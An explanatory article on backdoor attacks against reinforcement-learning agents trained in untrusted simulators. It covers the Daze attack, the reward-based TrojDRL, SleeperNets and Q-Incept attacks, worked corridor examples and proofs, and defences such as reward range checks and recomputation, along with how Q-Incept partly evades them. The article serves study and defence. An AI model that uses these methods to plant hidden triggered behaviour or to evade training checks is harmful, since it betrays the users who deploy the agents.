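# Untrusted simulators and reward-free backdoors in reinforcement learning

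## How agents are trained in simulators, and what a backdoor is

An agent trained in a simulator that someone else wrote can have a behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot that waits at a crossing until another robot has passed, but drives into the other robot when it sees a foam plus sign.

The attack, called Daze, plants this behaviour through the simulator alone. A simulator is a program that receives an agent's action and returns the next state of an artificial world. Daze neither changes nor reads the scores from which the agent learns. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on those scores, which seemed indispensable because of how training works. But an attacker might have to do without them, depending on who supplies each part of the training.

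### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the right action. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

Training runs in episodes, each made up of steps. At the start of an episode, the simulator sets an initial state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's limbs or the contents of a game screen. The agent reads the state and picks an action a using its policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network. The simulator carries out the action and returns the next state s′. This change of state is called a transition, and its probabilities, T, depend only on the current state and action. The reward function, R, then gives the step a numerical score, r. The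 learning algorithm uses many records of state, action, reward and next state to adjust the policy, and the process repeats.

A Markov decision process, M = (S, A, R, T, γ), consists of the states S, the actions A, the reward function R, the transition probabilities T and a discount factor γ, which the next paragraph explains. Real agents seldom see the whole state. The crossing robot, for instance, gets a stack of eight depth-camera images and has to infer from them where the other robot is. The precise term for such images is "observations", but Rathbun and colleagues mostly write "state" for both.

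What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is usually close to 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets 1 − γ as the probability, at each step, that the agent enters a state it can never leave and in which it receives no reward.

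For example, suppose an agent in an endless corridor of cells has two actions. "Forward" moves it one cell and earns a reward of 1, while "stay" earns 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that always goes forward collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a constant reward gives a finite sum whenever γ is below 1. On the other reading of γ, the rewards have a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step, so the agent can expect ten rewarded steps, which again total 10.

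The discussion below relies mainly on two quantities derived from the return. The value of a state, V_π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows policy π. The value of an action, Q_π(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. If π is "always forward", every cell of the corridor has the value 10. The action "forward" has the value 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and "stay" has the value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying once therefore lowers the expected return by 1, because the agent moves forward again on the next step. If the agent instead tosses a coin at every step to choose its action, it earns half a point per step on average, and every cell has the value 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

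The sums for "forward" and "stay" follow a general pattern, the Bellman equation:

Q_π(s, a) = r + γ · V_π(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′.

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The second term depends on the transition, and when γ is near 1 it is usually much larger than the first. In the corridor, it makes up 9 of the 10 points. Anyone who controls where an action leads can therefore change its value without changing the reward function.

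How an episode ends matters for the same reason. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library of training environments and gives the example of a racing car. If the task ends when the car finishes the last lap, everything after that has zero value, so the agent loses nothing by being on course for a crash just past the finish line. If the episode ends only because time ran out, the algorithm uses an estimate of the rewards still to come, and the agent learns to drive as though the race continues.

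The agent has to estimate these values from experience. Three learning algorithms appear repeatedly in the experiments on Daze. PPO (proximal policy optimization), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), alternates between gathering a batch of experience and using it to improve the policy. It removes the incentive to change the probability of any action too far at once. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), trains one network to choose actions and two others to estimate their values. It learns from the lower of the two estimates because such estimates tend to be too high. DQN (deep Q-network), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih and colleagues, 2013), learns from stored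 experience to estimate the value of each available action from the images on a game screen. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Who supplies which part

The user of a simulator normally chooses the learning algorithm and keeps the trained policy. The simulator supplies the transitions, and either the simulator or the user can supply the rewards. The argument for a reward-free attack depends on the situations in which the user supplies them.

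MuJoCo, for example, is a physics engine for robots and other jointed bodies, which Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and released as open source in 2022. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, one top-level function computes the forces and motions and advances the state of the simulation. The user sets the controls, calls the function and reads the new state. MuJoCo does not compute a reward, and neither does PyBullet, another common engine in robotics. Rathbun and colleagues designed their attack for this arrangement, in which the engine receives actions and returns states, while the user computes the reward separately, where the engine cannot access it.

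The split is easy to see in a standard practice task with a flat, two-legged simulated runner. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, an action consists of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each movable joint. The agent sees 17 numbers, eight positions and nine velocities. The reward is the forward speed minus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. If the runner moves 0.1 metres in a 0.05-second step with all six torques at full strength, its speed is 2 metres per second, the penalty is 0.6, and the reward is 1.4. Gymnasium calculates the reward on top of MuJoCo, and the user can change the weights on both terms. The penalty depends only on the agent's action, but the speed comes from positions that MuJoCo computed. An engine that moves the runner differently will therefore change the reward, even if the formula stays the same.

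Users also replace the reward formula altogether. *An Architecture for Unattended Containerized (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Webots* (2024), which is built around the robot simulator Webots, defines two reward functions for the same robot, one that gives a reward at every step and one that gives a reward only at the end of the episode. An attacker who had planned around the first would have found the second in its place. An attacker who publishes a general-purpose simulator faces this problem with every user, since each may set a different task.

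This division is far from universal, though. Towers and colleagues define a Gymnasium environment by a function that takes an action and returns both the new observation and the reward, so whoever publishes a complete environment also writes its reward function. Atari games are similar because the score comes from the game itself. The agents that Mnih and colleagues trained learned from the pixels and that score, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. Rathbun and colleagues ran many of their tests on Gymnasium's MuJoCo and Atari tasks, where they chose to keep their attack away from the rewards, though the software did not require it. This does not weaken their result much, because a method that works without changing the rewards is also available to an attacker who can change them.

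In the corridor, the natural way to divide the work is for the simulator to return the agent's position and for the user to give a reward of 1 whenever that position has increased by one cell. The simulator never receives the rewards, but they still depend on the positions it returns.

### Why simulators, and how policies reach real machines

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) says simulators are attractive because nothing that happens in one costs money, breaks a machine or hurts anyone. Users can also do things that the real world does not allow, such as running many copies in parallel, returning to any earlier state, or trying the same action twice from the same state to compare the outcomes. PQN, one of the algorithms the paper discusses, uses up to 1,024 copies of a simulator. The paper's definition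 of a simulator is broader than the one above because it includes rewards as well as transitions.

Agents need so much experience that training them in simulators is close to a necessity. Rathbun and colleagues trained each of their simulated runners and robots for two million steps, and one of their Atari agents for 40 million. At 0.05 seconds per step, the rate of the runner described above, two million steps would take a physical machine about 28 hours without a break, and it would spend much of that time moving at random and falling over. Outside robotics, researchers have used simulators to train agents for fusion reactors, carbon capture and water treatment, where nobody would let an untrained agent practise on a real plant. Many people who train agents this way depend on simulators or cloud services that outsiders provide.

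In "sim-to-real" transfer, an agent learns a policy in a simulator that closely imitates the real task, and the user then installs the finished policy on hardware. A policy that works in the simulator may fail on the real machine because the imitation is never exact. Lighting, textures, backgrounds and the way bodies move all differ somewhat from the real thing, and real sensors are noisier. The policy may also depend on some detail that exists only in the simulation.

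Domain randomisation is the usual remedy. The user or the simulator's developer varies the simulated world during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one version of it and, with luck, can handle the real world as another variation. SpotMicroAI's *Reinforcement Learning Environment*, from an open-source robot project, changes the terrain and the mass and friction of the robot's links each time the simulation resets. Other users add noise to the camera images, or disturb the agent's actions so that its movements differ slightly from the policy's output. These practices are legitimate and often necessary, but they mean that a well-made robotics simulator can behave irregularly by design, so an odd image or a misfired action is not in itself evidence of tampering.

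### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern in the agent's observations, such as the foam plus sign for the crossing robot or the small checkerboard that Rathbun and colleagues put in the corner of the screen for Atari agents. Formally, they describe the trigger as a function δ that turns an ordinary state s into a triggered state δ(s), and they require that no triggered state is also an ordinary one. If triggered states also occurred in normal use, the agent would misbehave at times the attacker had not chosen, and the user might notice.

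The target action, written a⁺, is what the attacker wants the agent to do when it sees the trigger. For the crossing robot, it was full speed on both wheels. In the corridor example, the trigger is a red lamp on the wall that is never lit in normal use, and the target action is "stay".

To tie the two together, the attacker has to show the trigger during training. The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training steps in which the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues used 1 per cent for robots and simulated bodies, and 0.3 per cent for Atari games. At 1 per cent, the trigger appears about 20,000 times in two million steps. That is plenty for the learning algorithm, but a person could still miss them. Attackers prefer a low rate because somebody might inspect any of the altered steps.

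The attacker has two aims, each with its own measure. The first is to make the agent take a target action when the trigger is present. The attack success rate measures how often the trained agent takes that action, or one close to it, when it sees the trigger. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, exact matches can be counted. Continuous actions, such as wheel speeds, rarely match the target exactly, so Rathbun and colleagues count a success if every component of the action is within 0.2 of its target. For example, if the target is full speed on both wheels, (1, 1), the action (0.9, 0.85) counts as a success but (1, 0.7) does not.

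This rate means little unless the target action is one the agent would otherwise avoid. If the attacker in the corridor had picked "forward" as the target, any competent agent would score 100 per cent without a backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues chose target actions that work against the task, such as accelerating into a junction that another robot is still crossing. Even so, any reported success rate needs to be compared with how often an untouched agent takes the same action in the same place.

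The other aim is to change nothing else. Researchers measure this by comparing the benign return, the total reward the trained agent earns when no trigger is present, with the return of an agent trained the same way without the attack. Rathbun and colleagues set a stricter formal requirement, that the two agents have the same value in every ordinary state. The benign return averages over whole episodes, so it could in principle hide a rare situation in which the backdoored agent does worse. It is also noisy, because two clean agents from separate training runs will earn somewhat different returns. "Unchanged" can therefore only mean that the backdoored agent's return falls within that spread.

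Unlike cruder poisoning, a backdoor must leave the agent's benign return unchanged so that the agent passes the user's tests. A simulator that ignored half of the agent's commands, or returned false positions, might leave the user with a policy that does badly at everything, but the user would notice at the first test and discard it. A backdoor also differs from an ordinary weakness. A strange object may confuse an agent that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoored agent has been trained to respond to one particular sight with one particular action, and the attacker knows both.

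In the corridor, a clean agent walks forward and earns 10. An agent that poisoning has reduced to choosing its actions by coin toss earns 5, whether the lamp is on or off. The backdoored agent earns 10 with the lamp off, the same as the clean agent, but stands still and earns nothing while the lamp is on.

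## Backdoors planted by changing rewards

The most direct way to make an agent stop at a red lamp is to reward it for stopping. An attacker who controls the rewards can train this second behaviour alongside the one the user wants. The earlier attacks with which Daze's inventors compared it are reward-based backdoors, meaning that the attacker must read or change the agent's rewards to plant them. Three of these attacks, published between 2019 and 2025, show what an attacker gains from access to the rewards, and so what an attacker without that access must replace.

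### A fixed bonus and a fixed penalty

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, described what they believed to be the first backdoor attacks on agents whose policy is a neural network. They trained agents on six Atari games and used a 3×3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen as the trigger. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to the state before it reaches the agent, then replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the attacker's target action and −1 if it takes any other. All other steps keep their true rewards.

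The attack needs the penalty as well as the bonus. Kiourti and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good each state is. The algorithm reinforces an action only if it turns out better than the estimate for that state. If every step with the patch earned a reward of +1, the agent would learn that states with the patch are good, but it wouldn't learn to prefer any particular action in them.

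Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The strong one has full access to what passes between agent and environment, as a company that trains agents for clients would. It also overwrites the agent's actions, forcing the target action on half of the triggered steps and a different action on the rest, so that the agent experiences both outcomes equally often. The weak attacker has only built or tampered with the environment, and must wait for the agent to try the target action by itself. This is close to a malicious simulator, but Kiourti and colleagues treated the rewards as part of the environment, so even the weak attacker could set them.

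In both attacks, altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent) was enough to make the agents choose the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, a clean agent that saw the patch continuously lasted 723 states on average before losing a life, while the agents from the strong and weak attacks lasted 24 and 26. Without the patch, the attacked agents lasted 660 and 621 states and the clean agent lasted 613, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Control over the agent's actions therefore gave the strong attacker almost no advantage in this game.

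These are experimental results on one family of games, and they come without a proof that the method would work elsewhere.

### When the bonus is too small

The corridor shows why a small bonus is sometimes enough. Suppose that, while the lamp is on, "stay" gives a reward of +c and "forward" gives −c. Either action leaves the agent in a cell worth 10, which contributes 9 after discounting. Staying is therefore worth c + 9 and going forward is worth −c + 9, so any positive c makes staying the better action.

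Now replace "stay" with "stop", which ends the episode, and make "stop" the target action. Nothing follows it, so it is worth only c. Going forward is still worth −c + 9, if the lamp comes on rarely enough for its later appearances to be ignored. The agent stops only if

c > −c + 9, which means c > 4.5.

With TrojDRL's bonus of 1, stopping is worth 1 and going forward is worth 8, so the agent goes forward. The attack gets harder when the agent gives future rewards more weight. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the future rewards that the agent gives up by stopping are worth 99, and c has to exceed 49.5 for the attack to work.

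*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that for any fixed bonus c and any poisoning rate, there is a task in which the target action remains the worse choice. No single bonus therefore works for every task. The proof does not rule out a fixed bonus that is large enough for one known task, because the task in the proof depends on c.

Large bonuses can also change the agent's ordinary behaviour, as another example in the same work shows. An agent can reach its goal by a short route or a long one, and the long route offers more chances to meet the trigger and collect the bonus. Once γ exceeds 1 − β, where β is the poisoning rate, the long route yields a higher return with the bonuses included, so the agent learns to take it even when no trigger is present. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, this happens when γ is above 0.99. The user may then notice the lower benign return.

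### Subtracting the value of the future

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun, Amato and Oprea built in response, replaces the fixed bonus with one that depends on what comes next. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

R′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γ · V_π(s′).

The term 1[a = a⁺] is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise. V_π(s′) is the value of the next state in the altered training process. The Bellman equation adds γ · V_π(s′) to the reward, which cancels the subtracted term. The value of an action is therefore 1 if it is the target action and 0 if not, regardless of future rewards.

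In the altered corridor, stopping at the lamp earns 1 and nothing follows, so it is worth 1. Going forward earns 0 − 9 = −9, and the 9 that follows brings its worth to 0. If γ rises to 0.99, the reward for going forward becomes −99 but going forward is still worth 0, so the attacker no longer has to guess how large a bonus to use for the task.

The remaining problem is the leak into ordinary states. A cell with the lamp on is now worth 1 to an agent that stops there, while the same cell with the lamp off is worth 10. Without a correction, the step that leads to the lamp would look worse than it is. The attacker therefore adds the discounted difference to the reward for that earlier step, raising the reward to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 9.1. The step is then worth 9.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 10, the same as if the lamp had stayed off.

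Rathbun and colleagues proved that, with both changes, every policy keeps its original value in every ordinary state. A policy that is optimal in the altered process always takes the target action at the trigger and is also optimal for the user's task. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. It also concerns optimal policies and exact values, which real training does not reach. In practice, the attacker must wait until an episode ends, then estimate the value of a state by adding up the discounted rewards recorded after it.

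The experiments covered six tasks: the Atari games Breakout and Q*bert, a car-racing game, merging on a motorway, steering a small robotic car and trading Bitcoin. SleeperNets reached an attack success rate of 100 per cent on all six, and its agents kept at least 96.5 per cent of a clean agent's return. A version of TrojDRL that does not alter the agent's actions reached 57.2 per cent on the motorway task and 73 per cent in car racing, where its agents kept barely a quarter of the clean return.

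These figures make SleeperNets look slightly better than it is, because they show the best of six settings for SleeperNets but the best of only two for TrojDRL, each over three training runs. In car racing, SleeperNets succeeded about 23 per cent of the time with the subtraction switched off and 97 to 100 per cent of the time with it fully on, so the formula clearly matters there. On the motorway task, the attack succeeded without the subtraction as long as the bonus was large. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this success to when the attacker intervenes.

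### During the step or after the episode

TrojDRL works in what Rathbun and colleagues call the inner loop, the exchange of states, actions and rewards at each step. As each state arrives, the attacker must decide whether to show the trigger, and must set the reward without knowing how the rest of the episode will go. SleeperNets works in the outer loop, where the attacker lets the agent complete an episode undisturbed and then edits the stored record before the learning algorithm uses it. The attacker can therefore see which rewards followed each step.

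SleeperNets assumes an attacker who has already broken into the server or desktop on which the agent trains, and so concludes that both kinds of attack need the same access. For such an attacker, the outer loop is no harder to reach. But the weak attacker in TrojDRL could succeed without breaking in, just by supplying the environment. In their later work on Daze, Rathbun and colleagues therefore describe the outer loop as more invasive. It often requires malware that can read and write the working memory of the victim's machine, where the training records are kept.

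A malicious simulator could carry such malware too, but only by doing things that no simulator has any reason to do. A simulator that does only its job is confined to the inner loop and may have no access to the rewards. Vyas, Caron and colleagues, who are outside the group, similarly object in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that existing backdoor research considers only training-time attacks that require full adversarial access.

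### Keeping the altered rewards in range

One weakness of SleeperNets is that its altered rewards can fall outside a task's normal range. In the corridor, true rewards are always 0 or 1, so a reward of −9 or 9.1 is plainly wrong. The same thing happens in real tasks such as Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5 when nothing restricted them. A program that flags any reward outside the normal range would catch these with no false alarms.

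Many training programs routinely clip or rescale rewards to make learning more stable, and this often removes the attack even if the user never inspects the rewards. If the corridor's rewards are limited to the range from 0 to 1, the attacker can offer at most 1 for stopping and can cut the reward for going forward only to 0. Stopping is then worth 1 and going forward is worth 0 + 9 = 9. Forcing the agent to stop on some of the triggered steps does not help the attacker either, because the agent tries stopping more often but stopping is still worth less than going forward.

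Rathbun, Oprea and Amato found a way around this limit in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presented at ICML in 2025. Their attack, Q-Incept, falsifies the record of what the agent did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps on which the agent chose well. In the stored records of those steps, the attacker adds the trigger to the state, replaces the agent's action with the target action, and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far.

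In the corridor, suppose the agent went forward from cell 4 to cell 5 with the lamp off. The edited record has the lamp on in cell 4, the action "stop", a reward of 1, and cell 5 as the next state. From such records the algorithm learns that stopping at the lamp is worth 1 + 9 = 10, while going forward at the lamp, with its reward cut to 0, is worth 9. The target action has the higher value, and every reward is within the normal range. The learned value of stopping is wrong because stopping actually ends the episode, but this error appears only after training.

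The attacker can also use steps on which the agent chose a bad action. On these steps, Q-Incept adds the trigger, leaves any non-target action unchanged, and sets the reward to the lowest value seen, so that ignoring the trigger looks like a mistake.

All of this still requires the attacker to read rewards. The attacker trains a separate value network on the agent's ordinary experience, including its rewards, to tell good steps from bad ones, and tracks the highest and lowest rewards to know how far an altered one may go. The extra network slows training. On Rathbun and colleagues' machine, training on Q*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets.

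They proved that an idealised form of the attack, in which taking the target action at the trigger leads where the best action would have led, achieves both of the attacker's aims with rewards that stay in range. The actual program only edits records, and it relies on an estimate of which action was best. How much this matters depends on the task. On the motorway task, Q-Incept succeeded 61.6 per cent of the time, but a version with a value network trained in advance reached 93.4 per cent. In a simulated network-defence task called CAGE-2, the success rate was 93.2 per cent with the falsified actions and below 5 per cent without them, which is good evidence that they account for most of the attack's success.

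The attack success rates below, in per cent, cover the four tasks that appear in both papers. The figures for unrestricted rewards come from the SleeperNets experiments and the others from the Q-Incept experiments.

| Task | TrojDRL, unrestricted | TrojDRL, in range | SleeperNets, unrestricted | SleeperNets, in range | Q-Incept, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
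| Q*bert | 98.4 | 22.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 100 |
| Robotic car | 86.7 | 54.0 | 100 | 87.0 | 100 |
| Motorway merging | 57.2 | 1.2 | 100 | 1.5 | 61.6 |

The in-range tests on Q*bert and the motorway used ten to twenty times as many triggers as their counterparts in the other set of experiments, so a shortage of triggers cannot explain the fall in those rows. The pattern fits the corridor well. In Breakout, the player can stand still for several steps without penalty, much like the agent that stays in its cell, so a small bonus is enough for the attack to work. On the motorway, merging to the wrong side can cause a crash, which ends the episode, so a bonus within the normal range is nearly useless. Even Q-Incept had to show the trigger on one step in ten to reach its 61.6 per cent, which is a lot for an attack meant to go unnoticed.

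### Recomputing the rewards

Rathbun and colleagues state that all three attacks fail if the attacker can neither read nor change the rewards. TrojDRL and SleeperNets fail because, without altered rewards, the red lamp that serves as the trigger gives the agent no reason to stop. Stopping is worth 0 and going forward is worth 10, whether the lamp is on or off. The reason is less obvious for Q-Incept, because replacing an action in a record does not itself involve a reward. But without rewards the attacker cannot tell which steps went well, and a simulator that only returns states never handles the stored records.

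A user who knows the reward formula can also defend against altered rewards by recomputing each reward from the logged states and actions and comparing it with the logged one. For example, if the formula gives 1 for a move from cell 4 to cell 5, a logged reward of −9 for that move has obviously been altered. Unlike a range check, this also catches a reward of 0 where the formula gives 1. It would expose the rewards that TrojDRL and SleeperNets alter, except where an altered value equals the true one.

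Q-Incept can partly evade this check. The falsified record in which the agent "stops" in cell 4 and arrives in cell 5 with a reward of 1 passes, because the position did increase by one. To detect it, the user would have to notice that the episode continued after a "stop", or compare the logged action with the one the agent sent to the simulator. Recomputing the reward does reveal when Q-Incept has cut a true reward of 1 to 0.

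For the check to work, the log has to contain everything the formula uses, which may be more than the agent sees. For example, a picture of a robot does not show its exact speed. The comparison has to come before any clipping or rescaling. It should also cover every step, because altered steps are rare. When one step in 4,000 is altered, as in TrojDRL, a random sample of 1,000 steps misses all of the altered ones 78 per cent of the time. An intruder who can edit the training records may also be able to edit the check, so it is safer to run the check on another machine, using a copy of the states made as they leave the simulator.

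None of this helps against an attacker who does not change the rewards. If a simulator carries out a different action from the one the agent chose, the user's formula still correctly scores the resulting state, so the recomputed reward matches the logged one.

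## Theory: how altered transitions alone can plant a backdoor

Daze replaces some of the agent's actions with others, depending on how the agent responds to the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the user's task, an agent that earns the most reward possible in such a simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and otherwise performs the task optimally.

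### What the attacker has to work with

The threat model, which states what an attacker knows and can do, assumes a developer who builds an accurate simulator, adds the attack to it and releases it. The developer does not know the user's task or learning algorithm and cannot read or change the rewards. The attack can only control which action the simulator carries out and alter superficial details of the state it returns, such as a few pixels. Like TrojDRL, the attack runs in the inner loop, so it has to alter steps as they happen, before it is clear which ones went well.

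Without the rewards, the developer needs a punishment that hurts in any task, and Rathbun and colleagues found one in random actions. The highest of several numbers is never below their average, so in every state the best action is worth at least as much as one drawn at random:

max over a of Q_π(s, a) ≥ average over a′ of Q_π(s, a′).

The two sides are equal only if all actions are worth the same. In the corridor, going forward is worth 10 and staying is worth 9, so a random action is worth 9.5. An attacker who doesn't know which action is better can still be confident that a random choice is worth less than the better action.

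The developer does need to know the range of possible actions so that the simulator can draw random ones. The developer also has to pick the target action before learning what the task is. Full speed on both wheels causes a collision at a busy crossing but has no notable effect on an empty road. The user's program may also convert the policy's output into motor commands, in which case the simulator receives those commands instead of the action itself. The theory leaves out this complication and takes the agent's action as the simulator's input.

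### Ordinary, triggered and dazed states

Besides ordinary and triggered states, a Daze simulator has dazed states. In these, it ignores the agent's choices and adds a mark different from the trigger, such as visual noise, to what the agent sees. The table below gives the rules, where β is the poisoning rate and p is the chance of remaining dazed.

| Current state | Agent's choice | Action the simulator executes | Next state |
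|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any action | The agent's action | Triggered with probability β, otherwise ordinary |
| Triggered | The target action | The action the agent would have chosen without the trigger | Ordinary |
| Triggered | Any other action | A random action | Dazed |
| Dazed | Any action | A random action | Dazed with probability p, otherwise ordinary |

When the agent obeys the trigger by choosing the target action, the simulator carries out the agent's usual action instead, so obeying does not reduce its reward during training. If the agent chooses any other action, it loses control for at least two steps, and the random actions taken in that time tend to lead to states with low reward under the user's own formula.

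Daze only changes whether the simulator executes the action the agent chose. Whichever action it executes, the environment responds as it would in an honest simulator, with the same gravity, friction and collisions. When actions are continuous, any action within a threshold distance τ of the target action counts as taking the target action.

The mark on dazed states matters to the attacker because without it, the agent's commands would sometimes misfire in what looked like ordinary states, and the algorithm would underestimate what ordinary actions achieve. The mark lets the algorithm learn separately that dazed states are poor and that actions leading to them are bad. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is why TD3, which estimates the value of the next state directly, learned the backdoor more reliably than PPO, whose learning signal varies more by chance.

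### The red lamp again

In the corridor example, going forward forever is worth 10. The trigger is the red lamp, the target action is "stay", and the probability p of remaining dazed is 0.5.

Suppose the agent chooses "stay" when the lamp is on. The simulator moves it forward anyway, because that is what the agent does in the same cell with the lamp off. The position goes up by one, the user's formula gives a reward of 1, and the agent continues from an ordinary cell:

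obeying = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

Now suppose the agent chooses "forward". The simulator tosses a coin to decide between the two actions, so the agent earns 0.5 on average, and it is then dazed. In a dazed cell, whose value is D, another coin toss earns 0.5 on average, and the agent is equally likely to stay dazed or to recover:

D = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × D + 0.5 × 10), which gives D = 5/0.55 ≈ 9.09.

ignoring = 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.09 ≈ 8.68.

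Choosing "stay" at the lamp is therefore worth 1.32 more than choosing "forward", even though all the rewards are genuine and staying is the worse action everywhere else. A higher p widens the gap. Ignoring the lamp is worth 9.05 if the agent always recovers after one dazed step, but only 5 if it never recovers.

After training, the user installs the policy in a real corridor, where nothing swaps its actions. The agent sees a red lamp, chooses "stay", and stays. During training, it had to make the same choice to carry on as before.

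### The assumption and the theorems

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, following it is better than taking one random action and following it afterwards:

V_π(s) > average over a′ of Q_π(s, a′).

Their Assumption 1 is that for every policy that is not reasonable, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state. Loosely, the best way to do the task never involves acting at random. They argue that the assumption excludes only a few odd tasks, because random commands usually make a robot fail.

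Taken literally, the formal version is stronger than the loose one, and even the corridor does not satisfy it. One counterexample is an agent that goes forward everywhere except in cell 3, where it tosses a coin. The assumption requires some policy to do better than this agent in every cell, including cell 5. From cell 5, the agent never returns to cell 3 and already earns the maximum of 10, so no policy can do better there. This is mostly a flaw in the wording, because the published proofs use the assumption only to show that a policy that acts at random somewhere cannot be optimal. That is true in the corridor, since tossing a coin in cell 3 lowers that cell's value.

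The theorems are about the altered process M′, which is the user's task M with triggered and dazed states added.

- **Theorem 1.** A policy that is optimal in M′ takes the target action in every triggered state.
- **Theorem 2.** A policy that is optimal in M′ is also optimal in M, in every ordinary state.

The proof of Theorem 1 compares M′ with a harmless version that has the same triggers and marks but lets a dazed agent control its actions. In the harmless version, the marks do not affect what an agent can earn, so the highest achievable value is the same as in the user's task. The highest value in M′ cannot be greater, because an agent in the harmless version could earn the same as in M′ by acting at random when dazed. An agent that acts optimally in ordinary states and obeys every trigger is never dazed, so it reaches this maximum. An agent that sometimes ignores the trigger acts at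 random for some steps and, by Assumption 1, falls short of the maximum, so every optimal policy in M′ must obey the trigger.

Theorem 2 follows because an agent that is optimal in M′ never enters a dazed state, and each of its triggered steps plays out as if the trigger were absent. The agent therefore experiences only the user's task, so it must also be optimal in M.

For continuous actions, the argument shows only that the agent's action lies within the threshold τ of the target, and the proof counts any such action as having zero error.

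Rathbun and colleagues also argue that the attack can still work when the assumption fails in some states. For instance, at a fork between two equally long paths, a random choice does not lower the agent's return, but a dazed agent will probably later reach states where random choices do lower it. This is plausible, though they do not prove it separately.

### From the best policy to a trained one

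Both theorems describe an agent that has found the best possible policy, which real training seldom does. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that learning algorithms will nevertheless produce policies that serve the attacker, because the algorithms are designed to maximise returns. That expectation is reasonable but not part of the proof. In the corridor, with a poisoning rate of 1 per cent and p at 0.5, an agent that goes forward everywhere and ignores every lamp has a value of about 9.88, compared with 10 for an agent that obeys. Training could therefore end within 1.2 per cent of the optimum without producing a backdoor. Only experiments can show whether an algorithm will learn from so small a difference. In most of the experiments by Rathbun and colleagues it did, with success rates above 90 per cent.

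The theorems also require that triggered and dazed states never occur in the original task. An extra number that only the simulator sets would meet this requirement by construction, but a shape in a camera image meets it only if nothing similar appears by chance. The theorems don't cover a real foam plus sign that looks slightly different from the simulated one, so the evidence that the backdoor transfers from simulator to robot is also experimental.

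The proofs also assume that the reward for each step depends on the action that the simulator executed. A user who computes rewards outside the simulator knows only the action that the agent chose. This makes no difference if the reward formula uses only positions. But suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that the user of the corridor gave a reward of 1 for choosing "forward" whether or not the agent moved. An agent that chose "forward" at the lamp would receive 1 then and 1 on every dazed step, for a total of 10. Choosing "stay" would bring 0 at the lamp and 9 afterward, for a total of 9, so the agent would ignore the lamp and Daze would fail.

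Many real formulas lie between these two cases. The one for Half Cheetah, the two-legged runner, combines speed with a penalty on the torques. If the target action is −1 on all six joints and the user computes the penalty from the agent's choice, the agent receives a penalty of 0.6 on each step where it obeys. This is small compared with the reward lost through several steps of random movement.

### The repeated state

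When the agent obeys, the simulator is supposed to execute the action that the agent would have chosen without the trigger. But the simulator cannot determine that action because it has no access to the policy. The practical version of Daze solves this with what Rathbun and colleagues call a null transition, in which the simulator returns the same state again without the trigger. The agent then chooses its usual action, one step late.

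They treat this as equivalent to the step in the theory. The delay has a price, however, because the repeated state takes up a training step and the user's formula scores it. They do not work out this price, so the following figures are an illustration and not theirs. In the corridor, the position has not gone up, so the repeated state pays 0, and obeying is worth

0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

instead of 10. The practical version also dazes the agent for a fixed number of random steps, n, after which the agent is back in an ordinary cell. Ignoring the lamp is then worth

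5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 10 × 0.9ⁿ = 5 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ.

This comes to 9.5 for one random step, 9.05 for two and 8.645 for three. Obeying is therefore better only if the daze lasts at least three steps. With a shorter daze, the best policy would ignore the lamp, and Theorem 1 would not hold for the actual program even though it holds for M′.

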